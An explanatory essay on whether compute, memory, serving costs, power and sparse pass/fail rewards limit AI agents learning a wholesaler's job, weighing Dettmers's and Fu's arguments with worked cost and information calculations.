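Developers could more easily accept a slower design if computing kept getting much cheaper. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that it won't. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and developed popular methods for running models with less memory. His argument has four premises:

1. **Computation is physical.** A chip has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Larger memories are slower because the data has further to travel.
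2. **Moving data dominates the cost.** Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but memory improves less. Memory already fills almost all of a chip, and extra arithmetic units would just wait for data.
3. **GPUs have stopped improving.** Their performance for the money peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once, such as faster memory and shorter number formats (16 bits, then 8, then 4).
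4. **Steady progress takes exponentially more computing.** Better GPUs used to cover that growth, but now developers have to pay for it.

Dettmers concluded in December 2025 that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. He expected improvements to whole racks of GPUs to run out in 2026 or 2027, and he considered the transformer close to the physical optimum.

The claim in Dettmers's title is broader than the wholesaler needs to worry about, because he counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, which refunds and stock orders don't require. He is also an enthusiastic user of agents, and recommended in January 2026 that they write over 90% of code and text. His one big failure was an email agent. After spending more than 100 hours building it, he timed himself and found that he was faster with plain Gmail because he still had to read and edit the agent's drafts, a problem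 that better hardware wouldn't have fixed.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later with an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises it. Fu accepts that physical constraints exist but thinks today's systems are far from reaching them.

He answers the claim that GPUs have stopped improving by arguing that developers waste most of the computing power they have. Leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically do, and serving customers often uses less than 10%. He also argues that training with 4-bit numbers still has a lot to offer. He addresses how much time is left for scaling by pointing out that the models in use had been trained on old hardware, and that clusters of over 100,000 of the newest GPUs had hardly begun to affect them.

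These gains multiply. If developers doubled the share of each chip's capacity they use, doubled the chip's speed by using shorter numbers, and trained on ten times as many chips, they would have 40 times as much computing power. That would cover more than two and a half years of growth if training runs grew fourfold every year. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic. He thinks designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one, according to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*.

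Dettmers could reply that these are one-off gains too. Developers can't use more than 100% of a chip, so raising use from 20% can improve performance at most fivefold. The low figure for serving customers may even support his second premise, because arithmetic units often sit idle when memory can't supply numbers fast enough. Fu is right only if software can reduce how much data has to move.

There is good evidence that it can. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model released in September, describes a KV cache a quarter the size of its predecessor's. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, said in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that arithmetic speed and memory speed both rose substantially over three generations of Nvidia GPUs, and that the ratio between them stayed fairly stable. That fits poorly with the idea that arithmetic is improving much faster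 than memory. However, Dettmers's claim is about performance for the money, and Pope didn't compare the chips' prices.

### What progress in 2026 can settle

Dettmers's deadline falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so his forecast could still come true. But he also suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, and that now looks wrong. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in the first half of 2026, and in November METR still found exponential improvement in some capabilities.

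This progress could have come from buying more GPUs or from better software and data, so it doesn't show that GPUs were still becoming better value. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash is comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding to V4-Pro, an earlier 2026 model with three times as many weights. If that is right, it supports Dettmers's view that research can matter more than scale, but weakens his view that changes to attention have little left to offer.

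To test his claim about hardware, someone would have to measure each year how much useful work a dollar of GPU time does with the same model and software, which strong benchmark results can't show.

Dettmers's argument is about how fast computing will improve. Even if he is right, present hardware may be powerful enough for an agent to learn one job, depending on how much memory and training the job takes.

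### The memory needed for six months of work

At the rate assumed earlier, the wholesaler's agent would accumulate 25 million tokens in six months. Suppose the harness removes a fifth of this as obvious waste, such as duplicate query results, and keeps 20 million. For an ordinary transformer, the KV cache takes up

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

For each token, the model stores a key and a value in every key-value head of every layer. Heads are parts of a layer that run attention separately, and the head size is the length of each key or value. A large model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 in each layer, and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. Each token then needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. Twenty million tokens need about 6.6 terabytes.

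Pope says one GPU in Nvidia's Rubin generation has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the cache alone would fill 23 of them. At his rough rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost $46 an hour, more than the $40 the wholesaler pays an employee to check orders. This would be a poor way to run an agent, but it is physically possible.

V4.1-Flash's main cache takes up 890 bytes per token. DeepSeek's first model needed about 0.39 megabytes per token, 437 times as much. At V4.1-Flash's rate, twenty million tokens would take up 17.8 gigabytes, about 6% of one Rubin GPU's memory.

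DeepSeek achieved this in three ways. The model merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, a method that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduced. Several layers share one set of entries, and the software stores most of the numbers in four bits each. Each layer also keeps a separate, more detailed record of the most recent tokens, which stays the same size however long the text gets.

The model also saves time by scoring the merged entries and attending only to the most relevant ones. Going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million increases the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter. DeepSeek reports that storing the numbers in four bits reduced performance only slightly and that the model still outperforms its predecessor overall, but both results come from the company's own tests.

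V4.1-Flash also supports only a million tokens of context. The calculation shows that storing 20 times as much would be cheap, but it doesn't show that the model could use it. Many models lose accuracy long before a million tokens, as the *ATLAS* results showed. *DeepSeek-V4* describes efficient long contexts as a foundation for exploring "online learning", so even DeepSeek doesn't treat them as a complete solution.

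One firm's KV cache could grow at this rate for eight years before it filled a single GPU, so Patel's objection that the cache can't keep growing is a weak argument against learning in context. Getting a model to find and combine the right details in so much text is a harder problem than fitting it in memory.

### What compaction saves and loses

Compaction reduces memory use for any model. If the agent summarises each day in 2,000 tokens, six months of summaries come to 250,000 tokens. In the ordinary model, the cache would shrink from 6.6 terabytes to about 82 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU with plenty of room left. V4.1-Flash would need only about 0.2 gigabytes.

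A compressed cache still has an entry for each short stretch of text, and the model picks out the relevant entries once it receives the question. A summary, by contrast, has to leave things out before anyone knows the questions. Suppose a supplier mentions in March that its factory closes for two weeks in August. A 2,000-token summary of the day might omit this, and the agent would then place an August order as usual.

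A complete log on disk protects against some of this and takes up little space. A year of text is far smaller than its KV cache, because each token is only a few letters long. But as with any stored document, the agent has to identify when to check it.

### Why separate weights cost more

Storing what the agent learns in its weights would avoid a growing cache, but then each customer needs different weights. Providers keep prices low by having many customers share one copy. Pope explains this with two estimates of the time a model needs to produce one more token for everyone in a batch:

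time for arithmetic = B × N / C

time for memory = (W + B × K) / M

B is the number of conversations in the batch, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and C is how many multiplications the hardware can do per second. W is the size of all the weights in bytes, K is the size of one conversation's cache, and M is how many bytes the hardware can read per second. The step takes at least as long as the multiplications or the memory reads, whichever is slower.

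W isn't multiplied by B because the hardware reads the weights once for the whole batch. Suppose a model has a trillion four-bit weights, which take up 500 gigabytes, and uses all of them for every token. Two Rubin GPUs could hold the weights and, at Pope's figure of 20 terabytes per second each, read them in 12.5 milliseconds. A customer alone on those GPUs would pay about $14 per million tokens for reading the weights. With 300 customers in the batch, each would pay about five cents per million tokens, plus the cost of reading their own cache.

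On most GPUs, arithmetic begins to take longer than reading the weights when a batch reaches roughly 300 conversations. The threshold is higher for the many large models that use only some of their weights for each token. If a model uses an eighth of them, the threshold is about 2,400 conversations. Pope says that serving customers without batching can cost a thousand times as much.

Big providers also spread a model over many GPUs. DeepSeek reported that the smallest unit it used to generate text with its V3 model had 320 GPUs, according to a comment on *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a forum thread. At $2 an hour each, those GPUs would cost $5.6 million a year. Dettmers thinks better software could let small users run a model of about 300 billion weights as efficiently as big providers do, but wrote that existing software didn't yet allow this.

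A private copy might still be affordable. At $2 an hour each, the two Rubin GPUs in the example would cost the wholesaler about $35,000 a year if it rented them day and night, or about $8,000 for 2,000 working hours. The newest GPUs probably cost more than $2 an hour, and the copy would sit idle for much of the day, but a firm that saved an employee's salary might pay for it anyway.

### What adapters save

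An adapter costs far less than a private copy, because most of the weights stay the same for everyone. The large matrix W of a layer is multiplied by the inputs of the whole batch at once. The software then adds each customer's own correction:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x is the input to the layer, and A and B are the two narrow LoRA matrices described earlier. The hardware reads W once for the whole batch, and only A and B differ between customers.

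A model with eight billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. If 1,000 firms each want their own version, full copies would take up 16 terabytes and fill the memory of 56 Rubin GPUs. An adapter 0.8% of the model's size, as in the earlier example, takes up 128 megabytes. The shared model and 1,000 adapters together need 144 gigabytes, half the memory of one GPU.

Ying Sheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that this works in practice. Their system, S-LoRA, served thousands of adapters from a single GPU with little overhead and handled up to four times as many requests as the standard software of the time. Serving costs are therefore a good argument against giving each firm a full copy of a leading model, but a weak one against weight updates in general. It is less clear whether an adapter can hold everything a clerk learns in a year.

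Training also costs money, but less than one might expect. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), Dettmers describes SERA, a method for training a programming agent on one firm's private code. His team used a larger model to produce 7,000 practice attempts in 19 GPU-days, which would cost about $900 at $2 per GPU-hour. A model with 32 billion weights trained on these attempts did as well on that code as the larger model, and did better with more data.

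With SERA, the agent practises on a firm's code before it does any real work there, so it isn't learning on the job. The results come from SERA's own developers, but suggest that a medium-sized firm could already afford to specialise a model every few months.

### The supply of memory chips and power

These prices assume that GPUs are available to rent. Fast memory is especially scarce relative to what agents need. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists computing, storage and the speed of moving data as the main obstacles to cheaper agents, and says that long-running agents strain both the fast memory beside the GPU and the slower disks that hold idle caches. In StationLM's *Reiner Pope*, a transcript of the same interview, Pope says fast memory is "not getting hugely better". He accepts that reading only part of the cache is a big improvement, but doesn't think it removes the limit on context length.

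A hardware shortage limits how many agents can run, and raises their price, before it limits what any one agent can learn. A Rubin GPU has room for about 16 caches of 20 million tokens, at 17.8 gigabytes each. A provider could serve more than 16 firms per GPU by moving caches to disk when they are idle, as most would be at night.

Suppose a GPU and its share of the cooling and networking use two kilowatts of power. A one-gigawatt data centre could then run one GPU for each of 500,000 firms. Running a GPU all year would use about 17,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1,750 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and the wholesaler could afford that. Giving every employee in the world an agent with its own GPU would take thousands of such data centres, so a shortage of power could delay widespread use for years even if it doesn't stop any particular firm.

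### How little a pass or fail teaches

Training has a limit that cheaper chips would only partly relieve. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an agent may work for hours and learn only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A bit is what one learns from a fair coin toss.

| Success rate | Information per attempt |
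|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

Suppose an attempt at a task in reinforcement learning takes six hours and 500,000 tokens, and is graded only as a pass or fail. The grade carries at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the model gets an error signal for every token, and a token that it gave a probability of 0.5 carries one bit. A text of the same length could therefore carry around 500,000 bits. Toby Ord has argued along these lines that reinforcement learning becomes very inefficient as tasks get longer.

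The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most of the information in a text concerns word choice. One bit about whether a refund was correct may be more useful to the wholesaler than thousands of bits about wording. But a single verdict doesn't identify which of several hundred steps caused a failure. GRPO also reinforces the useless steps in successful attempts, and needs many attempts to average out their effect.

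It also needs some attempts to succeed and others to fail. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts at a task, all 16 fail in about 85% of cases. They then have the same score, so there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

The table shows that reliable agents have a similar problem. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake in 100 attempts, so its practice produces few examples of what it still gets wrong. Improving from 99% to 99.9% through pass-or-fail training could therefore take much more practice than improving from 50% to 90%, even if the remaining mistakes are no harder to fix.

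Developers can get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit for finished steps or by training on corrections in words. A correction such as "You forgot that electronics prices are in cents" identifies the mistake and shows the agent what to do instead. In Fallah and colleagues' experiment, the method that could use feedback in words did much better than those that used only scores. Much of this limit therefore comes from the kind of feedback a firm collects, since a supervisor who explains her corrections would give the agent far more to learn from than one who clicks "reject".

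### Jobs that can't be rehearsed

A task can be easy to check and still be hard to train on. Patel's June 2026 essay gives computer use as an example. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, yet he observed that agents were improving much more slowly at computer use than at programming. He admits there are several possible reasons, including that models see less high-quality visual data in pretraining and that video fills the context window quickly.

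He thinks one reason is underrated, which is that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts at once from exactly the same starting point. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a faulty program, but they can't have a thousand agents practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Developers can build imitation websites instead. Patel says this takes a lot of human labour, but he expects rapid progress once agents can build accurate copies themselves. This part of the problem is therefore probably temporary.

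He doesn't think the same solution will work for building a company, winning court cases or trading profitably for a day. The agent has to act in the real world, and the result may take months or years. Nobody can then go back and change one decision to see whether the outcome would change.

The wholesaler's work includes both kinds of task. A developer could copy the order database and let an agent practise queries on it thousands of times. The developer could also replay old refund requests, because the refund policy determines the correct answer. But records of past negotiations with a supplier contain only the supplier's replies to what an employee wrote. They don't show whether the supplier would have agreed or walked away if the agent had demanded a bigger discount. Another language model could play the supplier, but the agent would then learn to negotiate with that model rather than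 with the real supplier.

Checking an agent's work may matter less for training than people assume, at least in programming. SERA's developers trained their agent without running any tests. They picked a random function in working code and told the larger model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it, though they hadn't planted one. The model usually found something to improve. They then had it describe the change in a bug report and make a second attempt from the report alone. If enough lines in the two versions matched, they kept both attempts as training data. This method doesn't need a reliable test, but it does need a program that agents can copy and change freely.

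### Whether practised skills transfer

AI companies are betting that agents won't need to practice every job beforehand. According to Patel, they hope that training on millions of checkable tasks will teach agents general skills, such as planning, recovering from mistakes and learning quickly from new information. An agent with those skills could then learn to deal with suppliers on the job, from its context. Patel says whether this will work is an open empirical question.

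Skills transfer between similar tasks. Before SERA, Dettmers's team trained a model with eight billion weights on 500 examples of one narrow exercise, in which the model had to find a function in a large program from a summary of what the function does. The model became almost as good as leading models at searching code. It also became much better at fixing real bugs. Across several models, scores on the exercise almost perfectly predicted scores on a standard test of bug fixing.

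Some evidence also suggests broader transfer. In the Apple study, records of work in a simulated laboratory helped an agent fix software, apparently because it picked up general habits from them. Newer models learned more from their notes than older ones did in Epoch AI's board game, which is obscure enough that developers probably didn't train on it. These results support the companies' bet that better training can improve learning during a session.

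The evidence is weakest for the work that Patel thinks can't be rehearsed. Models that were very good at programming also designed AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful. If practice on checkable tasks taught good judgment as readily as it teaches coding, the tests would probably have been better. More varied training could still narrow the gap, and a few disappointing tasks are too little evidence to rule that out.

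More computing power can't make the results of a real decision arrive sooner. The wholesaler could rent a thousand GPUs and still have to wait until next summer to find out whether dropping a supplier was a mistake. If it makes one such decision a year, its agent has to learn a lot from a single outcome, which present training methods are far from able to do. Notes are more promising, because the agent can record why it dropped the supplier and what happened afterwards, but it would still have to judge whether the next supplier is a similar case.
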